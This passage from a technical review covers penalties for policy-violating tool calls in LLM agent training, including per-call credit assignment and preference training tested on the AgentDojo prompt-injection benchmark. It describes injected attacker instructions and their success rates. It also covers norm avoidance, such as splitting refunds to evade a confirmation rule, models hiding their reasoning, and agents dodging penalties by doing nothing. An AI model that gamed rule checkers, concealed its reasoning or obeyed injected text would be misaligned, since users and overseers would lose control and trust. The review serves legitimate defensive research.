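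The constrained baseline without the paper's new method for assigning credit gave a correct answer with complete evidence for 51.8% of questions on one dataset and 31.0% on another. GRPO without the constraints reached 49.3% and 29.5%. The constrained baseline therefore showed no visible loss of success, although the two methods may differ in other ways. These scores don't measure how well the agents kept to the constraints.

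Other work applies constrained training to related problems. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) uses Girgis and colleagues' method on agents that handle clinical cases, and also removes actions that the environment doesn't allow at each step, which resembles combining a runtime blocker with a penalty. *ConstrainedSQL* trains models to write database queries, and balances several reward and constraint signals during training to discourage the model from exploiting any one of them. In *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and Lee, 2026), the "cost" is the expense of running the agent, which their method cut by up to 30% compared with other cost-aware approaches. None of these papers directly tests the refund problem, where the penalties are for tool calls that breach a written policy.

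#### What the limit does not settle

Even if λ is adjusted during training, the penalty can still make doing nothing more rewarding than attempting the task. For the earlier hard tasks, with 5% success and two violations per attempt, suppose $d = 0.05$ and η = 0.05. The first update raises λ from 0 to 0.0975, and doing nothing has a higher expected reward once λ exceeds 0.025.

If the agent then stops acting, violations fall to zero and λ starts to drop, but only by 0.0025 per update, so it takes 29 updates to fall back below 0.025. By then the agent may be doing nothing in every attempt. All the rewards in each group would then be equal, so lowering λ would not get the agent to act again. The developer can reduce this risk by holding λ at zero until the agent succeeds fairly often, and by capping λ well below Meng and colleagues' limit of 10.

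λ can also react too slowly. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe delayed correction as a common weakness of these methods. With a small step size, an agent that finds a new way to break a rule can practise it for many batches before the price catches up.

The agent may also break the rules as often as the limit allows. In a small grid world where Girgis and colleagues allowed 1% violations, the penalties shrank whenever the agent was under the limit, and its violation rate rose towards 1%. The developer should therefore set $d$ to a violation rate that would be acceptable in practice, not a higher one that the agent is expected to improve on. If the limit is zero, any false alarms from the checker keep $\bar{v}$ above it, and λ rises until it reaches its cap. The limit therefore has to be at least as high as the false-alarm rate.

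Finally, the limit applies to an average. With $d = 0.05$, an agent could break one rule in each of 5 attempts out of 100, or five rules in one attempt. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) contrasts this with a strict limit on every attempt, which is closer to what a bank would want for unauthorised transfers. Girgis and colleagues count each attempt as either violating or not, so $d$ limits the share of attempts with any violation. This is easier to interpret, but it treats an attempt with one violation the same as an attempt with five.

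### Making the penalty dominate

Some developers would rather put compliance above everything else from the start. Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, describes an agent that answers financial advisers' questions by calling a company's internal tools. The reward has four parts:

| Part | Range |
|---|---|
| Correct format | 0 or 1 |
| Correct tools and arguments | 0 to 1 |
| No unnecessary steps | 0 to 1 |
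| Compliance | 0, or −10 if the attempt breaks a rule |

A perfect attempt that breaks a rule scores 3 − 10 = −7, below any compliant attempt. Liu reports that a penalty of 5 was not enough and that 20 brought no further gain.

The order of the rewards can't explain why a penalty of 5 was too small, because any penalty above 3 already puts every violation below every compliant attempt. The size of the penalty may matter through GRPO's normalisation, but a very large penalty also shrinks the differences in advantage between compliant attempts. Suppose four compliant attempts in a group of eight score 3, three score 2, and the last attempt breaks a rule and scores −7. The violation raises the group's standard deviation so much that the advantage of an attempt scoring 3 is only about 0.3 higher than that of an attempt scoring 2, compared with about 2.1 higher if the last attempt had complied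 and scored 3.

The penalty was probably workable because violations were uncommon. At a violation rate of 12%, it subtracts an average of 1.2 points per attempt, while good work earns up to 3. If an agent broke rules in most attempts, the same penalty would make the reward negative for nearly all its work.

The violation rate fell from 12% to 0.8%, but Liu credits this mainly to a later stage of training on pairs of answers that compliance officers had compared. The figures also come from Liu's own account of a private system. The rules mostly concern what the agent says, such as promising investment returns, and Liu detects violations with text patterns and a learned classifier. The result is a useful example of how a company ranked compliance against correctness, but weak evidence that a penalty of 10 caused the drop in violations.

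### Whether any penalty is enough

A more general objection comes from normative reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn a task while following obligations and prohibitions. In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) argues that penalising forbidden actions doesn't guarantee what the agent will learn. The agent may favour some rules over others when they conflict, or break one deliberately, and the developer can't easily tell.

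Alcaraz describes two ways to combine rules with a task. One scores the agent's conduct and adds the score to the task reward, as a path penalty does. The other puts compliance first, and the agent pursues the reward only as far as compliance allows.

Adding a fixed penalty to the outcome reward does not deter violations when the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty. If an agent earned a point for every pound of sales, a penalty of 10 points would not stop it from breaking a rule to make a £500 sale. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation prevents this, but the reward is then the same after one violation as after ten.

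A verified outcome answers the first part of this objection because its reward is at most 1. A success with one violation therefore earns at most 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, that is less than the 0 earned by a failure with no violations, however valuable the success is to the customer. The additive design also accounts for the number of violations, since each further one subtracts another λ.

A penalty is guaranteed to outweigh everything else the agent can earn only if those earnings are capped. Liu's reward goes up to 3, so the penalty must be above 3. If the developer also gives a small credit for each compliant action, an agent that can collect the credit repeatedly may earn enough to offset the penalty for a violation, so the total credit per attempt needs a cap as well.

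A λ above 1 may also exceed $p/q$ for an agent that still breaks rules often, which again favours inaction. Giving compliance absolute priority doesn't solve this, because the agent would then prefer doing nothing to any plan with even a small risk of a violation.

Much of Alcaraz's point about guarantees still applies. The formula ranks attempts, but training only makes highly ranked behaviour more likely, and it can't penalise a violation that the agent never tries or the checker never catches. If two rules conflict, the count favours whichever choice breaks fewer rules, even if its violations are far worse. Giving each rule its own weight would help, but someone has to choose the weights.

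Alcaraz also describes norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to get around a norm in a way its designer didn't intend. Suppose the refund shop let the agent skip the confirmation for refunds under £5. An agent that owes a customer £12 could issue three refunds of £4 without asking. The database would show the right total, so $u = 1$, and the checker would find no violation, so $v = 0$. Every design in this comparison except the weighted sum would give this attempt full marks at any λ. The developer would have to change the rule to prevent it.

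## Assigning the penalty to the action that broke the rule

All of these reward designs give each attempt a single number, which GRPO turns into one advantage shared by every token the model wrote. So although a penalty lowers the reward for attempt B, the correct refund made without asking the customer, training can still make the unconfirmed refund more likely.

### Why training can reinforce a penalised success

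The table shows the additive reward, $u - \lambda v$, for the four refund attempts. Each advantage is the attempt's reward minus the group's average. GRPO would then divide the advantages by the standard deviation, which changes their size but not their sign.

| Attempt | $u$ | $v$ | Reward, λ = 0.3 | Advantage | Reward, λ = 1.2 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.725 | 1 | +1.4 |
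| B | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | +0.425 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.275 | 0 | +0.4 |
| D | 0 | 2 | −0.6 | −0.875 | −2.4 | −2.0 |

At λ = 1.2, the penalty for one violation is larger than the reward for a success, so B's reward is negative. Its advantage is still positive because D's two unauthorised refunds lower the group's average reward to −0.4. Without D, the average would be 0.27 and B's advantage would be −0.47.

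Splitting B's advantage into an outcome part and a violation part shows how much a larger λ can help. With $\bar{u}$ and $\bar{v}$ as the group's averages,

$$A_B = (u_B - \bar{u}) - \lambda(v_B - \bar{v}) = 0.5 - 0.25\lambda$$

B's advantage turns negative only when λ is above 2. If D had made four unauthorised refunds instead of two, the average number of violations would be 1.25, and B's advantage would be $0.5 + 0.25\lambda$. No penalty, however large, would then make B's advantage negative, because B had fewer violations than average. This is most likely early in training, when many attempts contain several violations.

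A single score also affects steps that broke no rule. D looked up the order before refunding it, as the shop requires, but its negative advantage makes that look-up less likely too. The effect cancels out in this group because all four attempts began with a look-up and their advantages add up to zero, but it wouldn't for a harmless step that appears mostly in attempts with violations.

### When violations provide a signal that the outcome lacks

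The variance formula given earlier for the additive penalty is one case of a more general one. Li and Shi write the total reward as $R = O + \beta\Phi$, where $O$ is the outcome, $\Phi$ is a score for the path and β is its weight. The variance of the reward within a group is then

$$\text{Var}(R) = \text{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\text{Cov}(O, \Phi)$$

The additive penalty is the case where $\Phi = -v$ and $\beta = \lambda$.

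When every attempt in a group fails, as with C and D, the terms that involve the outcome are zero, so the model can learn only from the path score. The same is true when every attempt succeeds, as with A and B, where a penalty can still distinguish the attempt in which the model asked from the one in which it didn't.

In a mixed group, all three terms matter. For the four refund attempts at λ = 0.3, they are 0.25, 0.06 and 0.08. The last is positive because the successful attempts broke fewer rules on average, so the outcome and the penalty mostly favour the same attempts. But variance only shows that the update will change something, and in this group the update still reinforces B even though the variance is high.

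The path score also has to differ between attempts. If all four attempts skipped the confirmation once, the penalties would be equal and would cancel. Li and Shi argue that penalties usually differ early in training, when some attempts make a bad move and others don't. Rewards for progress differ less reliably. On SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, they considered scoring attempts by the share of hidden tests that passed. Two thirds of the 48 bugs they examined had only one failing test, so partial progress was impossible. On the rest, a 30-billion-parameter model passed no tests in 156 attempts.

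### Two channels

Li and Shi's method keeps the outcome and the violations apart until the last step:

1. The success check returns $u$ for each attempt. GRPO normalises it within the group and gives the resulting advantage to every token in the attempt.
2. The rule checker reads the calls. It attaches a penalty of −λ to the tokens of each call that broke a rule, and a compliance credit of +β to an action that a rule required.
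3. The program normalises these path scores separately from the outcome.
4. It adds the two results, so each token has its own advantage.

*Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar split for models that answer questions in a single response. It applies the process advantage only to the reasoning tokens and the outcome advantage to the whole response.

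The third step requires choosing which scores to compare. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, standardises each step's score over all the steps of all attempts in a group. Its scores come from a critic model, but the same calculation works with a rule checker. The four refund attempts contain eight tool calls, three of which broke a rule. If a violation scores −1 and any other call scores 0, the average is −0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. The table leaves out compliance credits and multiplies the path advantage by a weight before adding it.

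| Call | Outcome advantage | Path advantage | Total, weight 0.3 | Total, weight 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's look-up and confirmed refund | +1 | +0.77 | +1.23 | +1.93 |
| B's look-up | +1 | +0.77 | +1.23 | +1.93 |
| B's unconfirmed refund | +1 | −1.29 | +0.61 | −0.55 |
| C's look-up | −1 | +0.77 | −0.77 | −0.07 |
| D's look-up | −1 | +0.77 | −0.77 | −0.07 |
| D's two unconfirmed refunds | −1 | −1.29 | −1.39 | −2.55 |

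At a weight of 1.2, the update makes B's look-up more likely and its unconfirmed refund less likely, which no single score for the attempt could do. At 0.3, the update still reinforces the unconfirmed refund. The weight has to exceed about 0.77 here, so the developer still has to choose it carefully. But D can no longer make B's violation look good, because a call that scores −1 can't score above the average, however many rules the rest of the group breaks.

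#### Rare violations and false alarms

If a share $p$ of the calls in a group broke a rule, the path advantage of each violation is

$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

The normalised score for a violating call is −1 when half the calls are violations and about −10 when one in a hundred is. Separate normalisation therefore penalises each violation more heavily when violations are rare, which serves Li and Shi's aim of keeping the outcome reward from outweighing a sparse path signal.

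Separate normalisation also amplifies a false alarm by the same amount. Suppose eight attempts make three calls each and the checker wrongly flags one of the 24. That call gets a path advantage of −4.8. If half the attempts succeed, each success gets an outcome advantage of only +1. One remedy is to cap the advantage. *EG-GRPO* (2026), a method for training search agents, limits each step's advantage to a fixed range.

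Comparing calls rather than attempts also produces an update when all the attempts are identical. If every attempt looks up the order and then refunds it without asking, the refunds get −1 and the look-ups +1. The update then makes refunds less likely but doesn't reward asking first, because no attempt in the group did so.

#### Whether earlier steps should share the penalty

*EG-GRPO* applies the penalty for a badly formatted final answer only to the last step, so that it doesn't reduce the credit for earlier searches that found good evidence. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) also attaches process rewards to the steps that earned them, but it combines them with the outcome before it calculates advantages. Each step's advantage then depends on its own reward and the rewards that follow it, so in attempt B, the look-up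 would share the penalty for the refund.

Sharing the penalty makes sense when an early mistake causes later ones. Most of a checker's rules don't need it, because the checker has already identified the call at fault. B's look-up, for example, did not cause the unconfirmed refund.

It is harder to decide whether to penalise the model's reasoning. If the model writes "I'll just issue the refund" and then makes the call, a penalty on the call alone misses the sentence that contains the decision, and the outcome reward can still reinforce that sentence. *Plug-and-Play Verifier* applies each step's advantage to everything the model wrote in that step, including the reasoning, which would also discourage the decision. However, this puts more pressure on the model to hide its reasoning.

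### Evidence that the placement matters

Li and Shi tested this placement on the four-stage chains of file operations described earlier, which Qwen3-4B initially solved about 8% of the time. When they combined the credits and penalties into one score per attempt, the agent needed twice as many episodes to reach the target success rate.

This ablation tested credits and penalties together, so it doesn't show what moving the penalties alone would achieve. Combining everything into one score also removes the separate normalisation, which may account for part of the difference. And the rules describe the steps needed to finish these tasks, so the experiment measures how quickly the agent learned to succeed rather than how well it learned a rule that doesn't affect the outcome.

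Board games and puzzles test step-by-step credit more cleanly. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B on noughts and crosses, Sudoku and Minesweeper. One version was rewarded only for the final result. In the other, a program judged every move, and the algorithm compared each move with those made on the same turn in other attempts. Judging each move raised the share of Sudoku puzzles solved from 48.4% to 56.3% and of Minesweeper games won from 3.9% to 10.4%.

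In these games, the program can identify good moves. A rule checker can only identify certain bad calls, so it can't guide an agent through a task in the same way. The result supports judging steps individually, but it is weaker evidence about penalties.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that the checker's errors distort the update in proportion to how often they occur, but their proof leaves out normalisation within the group. Without normalisation, a checker that is wrong about 1% of calls should do little harm, whereas normalisation can turn a single false alarm into a large penalty.

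### When every attempt fails

Li and Shi tested what a path signal does without help from the outcome by training an 8-billion-parameter model on bug-fixing tasks from SWE-smith. The agent works in a copy of a software repository, and a hidden test checks whether it has fixed the bug. The model solved practically none of the tasks, so the outcome reward gave it almost nothing to learn from.

They gave credit for running tests and for making edits that a program could verify. They penalised repeating a command that had just failed and editing without testing. Each version ran with two seeds.

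| | Outcome only | With the path channel |
|---|---|---|
| Productive actions per episode | 1.5 and 1.5 | 6.5 and 11.4 |
| Test runs per episode | No comparable rise | 7.6 and 12.9 |
| Tasks solved | About zero | About zero |

Li and Shi acknowledge that test runs and productive edits rose partly because the path channel rewarded them directly. They put more weight on the drop in penalised behaviour, which they say this reward didn't affect. That is convincing for repeated commands but less so for untested edits, since running more tests also leaves fewer edits untested. The experiment shows that a path signal can change an agent's behaviour when the outcome can't, but not that the change helps, because the agent ran many more tests and still fixed nothing.

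#### A path signal that took over

When every attempt fails, whatever the path signal rewards can become the agent's whole objective. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) studied this by giving the agent a small reward for correctly predicting what it would see next. The main environment was ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, where a success earned 10 points and the prediction reward had a weight of 0.1.

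All eleven runs that kept both this reward and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation collapsed. On ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks. Lowering the weight to 0.03 or 0.01 still left final success at 1% or less. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which the division cancels the weight when every attempt in a group fails. When Wang removed only the division, success returned to the level of a run without the prediction reward.

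The calculation pooled up to 200 steps from four attempts. An advantage calculated from four attempts can't exceed 1.5, but Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 with the pooled steps. A penalty normalised over calls can reach similar values, which is another reason to cap it.

However, all of Wang's runs also included a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, and the runs without the prediction reward never collapsed, so a small penalty in all-fail groups is not enough to ruin training. Wang argues that a signal is dangerous for as long as it keeps varying while the outcome doesn't. A penalty stops varying once the violations stop, but they can stop either because the agent has learned to comply or because it has stopped acting.

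#### Using step scores only when the outcome is silent

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, limit the influence of step scores by switching them on only when every attempt at a problem fails. They train models on mathematics, and the scores come from a process reward model, which is a learned model that judges each step of a solution. If at least one attempt succeeds, their method uses the outcome alone. Otherwise, each step receives its own score plus the scores of all later steps:

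$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in attempt $i$, and $S_i$ is the number of steps. The method then standardises these sums over all the steps in the group.

VeriGate raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six benchmarks to 27.8%, from 24.8% with the outcome reward alone. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, a set of competition problems called AMC. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 42.0% to 43.6%. When Agrawal and colleagues always applied the step scores and dropped the outcome reward, the smaller model's accuracy fell to 21.7%.

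The same switch would work poorly for a path penalty. Two of the four refund attempts succeed, so VeriGate would leave the violations unpenalised and reinforce B as strongly as A. It would also leave them unpenalised when every attempt succeeds, even though only a penalty can teach an outcome-neutral rule in those groups. Agrawal and colleagues need the switch because their learned scorer can be wrong about what makes a good solution. A developer with a well-tested rule checker has less reason to turn the checker off.

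### Normalising several rewards separately

Even when all the rewards apply to the whole attempt, adding them before normalising can discard information. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, show this with two attempts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. Suppose one reward is for success and the other is for keeping the rules. If the first attempt earns neither and the second earns one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the second attempt earns both, the advantages are exactly the same. (These values use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the one in the earlier examples.)

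GDPO normalises each reward within the group, adds the results and then normalises again over the whole training batch. Before that last step, the attempt that earns both rewards gets +1.41 and the attempt that earns one gets +0.71.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on tool calling, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. The gains with a 3-billion-parameter model were smaller.

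They also tried Wang's remedy of not dividing by the standard deviation. The smaller model learned to make correct calls but got the format right 0% of the time. The reward for correct calls probably dominated because it ranged from −3 to 3, while the format reward ranged only from 0 to 1, and without the division nothing put them on the same scale. Removing the division can stop a tiny signal from dominating, but it can also leave a small penalty with too little influence.

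Girgis and colleagues give a formula for the way GRPO interferes with λ. If the program adds up the rewards first, the effective weight of each penalty is

$$\tilde{\lambda}_k = \lambda_k \frac{\sigma_{C_k}}{\sigma_S}$$

where $\sigma_{C_k}$ is the spread of violations of rule $k$ and $\sigma_S$ is the spread of the combined reward. The weight therefore depends on how the attempts in a group happened to vary. In their grid world, the effective weights for reaching the goal and avoiding lava swapped order during training. Normalising separately did better in all three of their driving comparisons and at all three model sizes on grade-school mathematics. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of correct answers from 73.1% to 88.7%.

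But normalising each reward separately is not enough on its own. GDPO, the rival method that got 76.8% in that mathematics test, also does this but doesn't adjust the weights during training.

#### Keeping the outcome in charge

Putting every reward on the same scale can give minor ones too much influence. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a log of practical lessons from training language models, records four attempts to use GDPO or variants of it. None beat a baseline that combined the rewards into one score and counted the secondary ones only for correct answers. The first attempt normalised five rewards separately, and the log attributes its failure to dilution. One run also ran out of memory, so the log is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but dilution is a plausible risk. If each of 16 rules had its own channel with equal weight, success would be one signal among 17. It is safer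 to put all the rules into one path channel and set its weight relative to the outcome's.

Lowering a weight may have less effect than a developer expects. Liu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with a reward for correct answers and another for staying within a length limit. Halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers had a much larger effect. On AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, accuracy with GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The gain in accuracy may justify more violations of a length limit, but it probably doesn't justify more unconfirmed refunds.

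*PAPO* (2026) combines this kind of gating with separate normalisation. It compares process scores only among correct answers, then adds the result to the ordinary outcome advantage. If a rule checker supplied the process scores for the four refund attempts, A would get +2, B would get 0, and C and D would get −1 each. The update would no longer reinforce B's unconfirmed refund, but it would not discourage it either. It would also penalise D's two unauthorised refunds no more than C's failure to finish. Attaching the penalty to the call that broke the rule fixes both problems, provided the penalty outweighs the reward for success.

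## Training on recorded runs instead of live rewards

Every method so far scores the agent's attempts while it trains, so the developer has to choose a penalty weight, normalise the scores and keep a working copy of the agent's tools connected to the training program. A simpler option is to record a batch of runs, sort them by the same two verdicts (success and violations), and train the agent on the sorted recordings.

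Yu calls his version of this approach Policy-Verified Self-Training (PVST). It uses only two facts about each run: whether the run succeeded and whether it contains a violation.

### Sorting the runs

PVST has four steps:

1. The agent attempts each training task several times, and the developer saves the runs.
2. The rule checker, which Yu and colleagues compiled from a written policy, replays each run and marks the calls it would have refused.
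3. The agent learns to imitate its own clean successes. This is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the tokens the agent wrote in those runs.
4. The agent trains on pairs of runs at the same task. The chosen run is a clean success. The rejected run contains a violation, and the developer cuts it off just after the message that made the first forbidden call.

For the four refund attempts, the sorting looks like this:

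| Attempt | $u$ | $v$ | Fine-tuning | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Imitated | Chosen |
| B | 1 | 1 | Left out | Rejected, cut after the unconfirmed refund |
| C | 0 | 0 | Left out | Left out |
| D | 0 | 2 | Left out | Rejected, cut after the first unauthorised refund |

This gives two pairs, A over B and A over D. Pairing A with B teaches the agent what the outcome reward could not.

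C is never used in a pair. It broke no rule, so it can't be the rejected run, and it failed, so it can't be the chosen one. A task also yields no pairs unless the agent has completed it at least once without breaking a rule. When every attempt fails, a live penalty can still separate C from D, but PVST has no pairs to train on.

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes imitating filtered runs as standard practice for agents, with the major limitation that failed runs go unused, because imitating them would teach the agent their mistakes. To use them, it has a language model mark which of their steps are worth learning from. A rule checker could mark the forbidden steps, but it couldn't assess whether the others were good. PVST's pairs use some failed runs without needing that assessment.

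### How a preference pair changes the model

The fourth step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for training language models on pairs of answers that people had compared, without first building a separate model to score answers. The loss for one pair, which training tries to reduce, is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

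Here $x$ is the task, $y^+$ is the chosen run and $y^-$ is the rejected one. $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to the text the agent wrote in a run, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy.

Training lowers the loss by making the chosen run more likely than it was under the frozen copy, relative to the rejected run. At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Suppose the logarithm later reaches +5 for the chosen run and −15 for the rejected one. With Yu's β of 0.1, the scaled difference is 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the loss drops to 0.13. The pair's weight in the update also drops, from 0.5 to 0.12, so training concentrates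 on pairs the model still ranks wrongly.

The loss depends only on the difference between the runs, so it can fall even if both become less likely, as long as the rejected run's probability falls faster. Yu therefore adds a small supervised term that raises the probability of the chosen run.

The cut doesn't fully isolate the forbidden call. B's look-up comes before its refund and stays in the rejected run, so the loss discourages the look-up too, although A's look-up offsets this when the two runs begin the same way. Other methods compare alternatives at a single turn. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) branches a conversation at one turn, lets the agent finish the task from each branch, and pairs a turn that led to full success with one that didn't. Its verifier can include policy conditions, so breaking a rule can count as failure. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) searches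 failed runs for steps where a different action would have led to success. That search would skip attempt B because it succeeded, so the checker would have to pick the step for rules that can be broken without changing the outcome.

### The AgentDojo experiment

Yu ran his main experiment on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a prompt-injection benchmark that pairs every user task in a simulated setting with every attacker goal in that setting. Neither of its two checks uses a language model, because planted text might mislead that model too.

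AgentDojo doesn't include a security policy, so Yu wrote a one-page policy for each of the three settings he used: a bank, a travel agency and an office. Most of the compiled rules forbid the agent from acting on something the user didn't name, such as an email address that appears only in a document.

The agent was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Yu held out about 30% of the user tasks in each setting for testing and recorded the agent's attempts at the rest, with and without attacks. He selected 158 clean successes from the 2,351 recorded runs for the agent to imitate, with at most eight per task, and built 113 pairs from the same runs.

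The table shows results on about 240 held-out combinations of task and attack, with no runtime blocker. Every version in the last four rows started from the agent that had imitated clean successes. Figures with a ± are averages over three training runs, and the other trained versions were trained once each.

| Training | Task success | Successful attacks | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
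| None | 35.5% | 12.4% | 37.2% |
| Imitating all successes | 35.4% | 5.4% | 30.8% |
| Imitating clean successes | 40.2 ± 3.3% | 5.5 ± 1.2% | 28.8 ± 2.0% |
| Pairs, rejected run chosen by the checker (PVST) | 39.9 ± 1.9% | 0.5 ± 0.2% | 10.3 ± 0.9% |
| Pairs, rejected run is any failure | 45.1 ± 0.2% | 1.2 ± 1.2% | 20.2 ± 2.8% |
| Pairs, rejected run is a failure with no violation | 41.0 ± 3.4% | 6.5 ± 1.1% | 31.9 ± 0.9% |
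| Pairs, rejected run is a successful attack | 40.2% | 0.4% | 22.0% |

PVST cut violating runs by nearly three quarters and reduced the attack success rate from one in eight to about one in 200. Task success didn't fall overall, though part of the improvement came from the model avoiding some tools even when the user needed them. For a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the share of violating runs fell from 37.3% to 10.2% in a single training run.

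PVST also needed few pairs. For the same starting model, the violation rate fell from 29.5% without pairs to 17.3% with 28 pairs. It was 11.8% with 56 pairs, 6.2% with 73 and 9.2% with all 113. Each figure comes from one training run, so the rise between 73 and 113 pairs may well be noise.

### What the controls isolate

The two imitation rows differ only in whether the checker filtered the examples. Filtering made little difference because most successful runs were already clean, so the two sets of examples were nearly the same.

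Yu tested whether preference training reduces violations whatever the rejected runs contain, just by moving the agent towards its successes. The rejected runs in this control had failed without breaking a rule, and the agent did no better than after imitation alone. The control had only 73 pairs, 6 of them from the bank, while PVST had 30 from the bank. But the version of PVST with 73 pairs reached 6.2%, so the number of pairs can't explain the gap, though the different mix of settings might explain some of it.

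When any failure could serve as the rejected run, 55% of the rejected runs happened to contain a violation, and the result fell about halfway between the violation-free control and PVST. This version also had the highest task success, 45.1%, probably because rejecting ordinary failures taught the agent something about finishing tasks that it didn't learn under PVST, where only runs with violations were rejected.

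The last row shows an agent trained with rejected runs chosen by the benchmark's own attack check. Earlier defences against prompt injection construct attack examples of this kind for training. The agent resisted attacks as well as the PVST agent but broke rules twice as often. Only 34 of the 63 rejected runs contained a violation that the rule checker recognised. An attack can succeed without one, for instance when the agent pays an account that already appears in the user's payment history. An agent can also make a forbidden call during an attack that fails.

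All of these comparisons use the same checker to choose the rejected runs and to count violations in the test. That favours PVST, since an agent trained to satisfy a checker should do well on that checker's count, even where the checker is wrong. On the separate attack check, PVST, the any-failure version and the attack-labelled version all score between 0.4% and 1.2%, and only the violation-free control stays high, at 6.5%. These results are evidence that the rejected runs need to contain bad conduct, but not that the checker chooses them better than the alternatives do. Even the attack check isn't fully independent, because Yu wrote some of the policies and predicates with the benchmark's attacks in mind.

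#### Choosing the run and locating the call

The checker determines which run in each pair to reject and where to cut it. Yu separated the effects of these two choices by changing one at a time. The table gives the share of runs with a violation for each variant, based on one training run per variant.

| How the rejected run was chosen | Cut at a random message | Cut at a particular call |
|---|---|---|
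| Failure with no violation | 32.3% | – |
| Successful attack | 22.0% | 19.8% (first call that changes something) |
| Violation found by the checker | 16.9% | 9.2% (the forbidden call) |

Choosing the right runs accounts for about two thirds of the improvement over the violation-free control, even when the runs are cut at random points. Cutting at the forbidden call accounts for the rest. A random cut can fall before the violation, and training then discourages steps that had nothing wrong with them.

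The benefit of locating the call is less certain. Some long office tasks exceeded the model's context limit, so Yu repeated the comparison on the 230 cases that every version completed. On these, the gain from the cut was 6.9 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval (0.0 to 17.3) reached zero. Choosing runs with the checker rather than using violation-free failures had a clearer advantage of 19.7 points (95% interval 8.8 to 32.7).

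For runs chosen by the attack check, cutting at the first change helped slightly across all cases, but on the 230 shared cases the violation rate rose from 18.7% to 20.4%. The first change an agent makes isn't necessarily the forbidden one, and cutting precisely at the wrong change does little good.

### How far the training transfers

The training attacks all used one template, a planted message telling the agent to do the attacker's task first. When Yu tested the agent with a template it had not seen, violating runs fell from 37.7% to 11.0% and successful attacks from 14.3% to 1.2%. The violation-free control stayed at 33.2%. So the agent had learned more than to ignore a particular wording. But the attackers' goals were the same as in training, so the test doesn't show how the agent would handle a new goal.

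In a harder test, training only on the bank and the travel agency reduced violating runs in the office from 34.8% to 16.7%, compared with 14.1% for an agent that had also trained in the office. Imitating clean successes from the bank and the travel agency reduced them only to 28.8%.

The office was not entirely new, however. It shares two tools with the travel agency, one for sending email and one for creating calendar events. Three of its four rules also use predicates from the training settings, which check whether the user named the target or asked for a change. Most of the improvement came from the shared tools:

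| Office tool | Also in training? | Violating runs before | Violating runs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a calendar event | Yes | 22.6% | 8.3% |
| Send an email | Yes | 16.1% | 0.0% |
| Delete an email | No | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Delete a file | No | 3.9% | 8.3% |

The agent had seen the predicates in both deletion tools' rules during training, yet it broke the rule on deleting files more often than before. These percentages come from only a handful of runs, but they suggest that the agent learned to be careful with particular tools as well as with targets the user hadn't named. Yu claims measurable transfer rather than a general understanding of policies, and one training run can support about that much.

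### A less encouraging result

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, found rejected examples to be of little use. They built a simulated office where each tool has a label for its effect, such as "reads" or "can't be undone". A program can then replay a run and find deletions or emails that the user never confirmed, repeated changes, and changes to records the agent hadn't read.

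The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on correct runs, then trained it with DPO on pairs that shared the same conversation up to the turn where they differed. The rejected turn contained either a deliberate mistake or a call that the program had shown to be unnecessary. A control model trained for the same number of extra steps on correct runs only. The table shows the results on 547 online shop tasks with tools that the agent had never used.

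| Version | Task success | Unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.4% | 7 |
| Fine-tuned on correct runs | 82.6% | 24 |
| More fine-tuning (control) | 83.7% | 24 |
| DPO | 67.1% | 5 |

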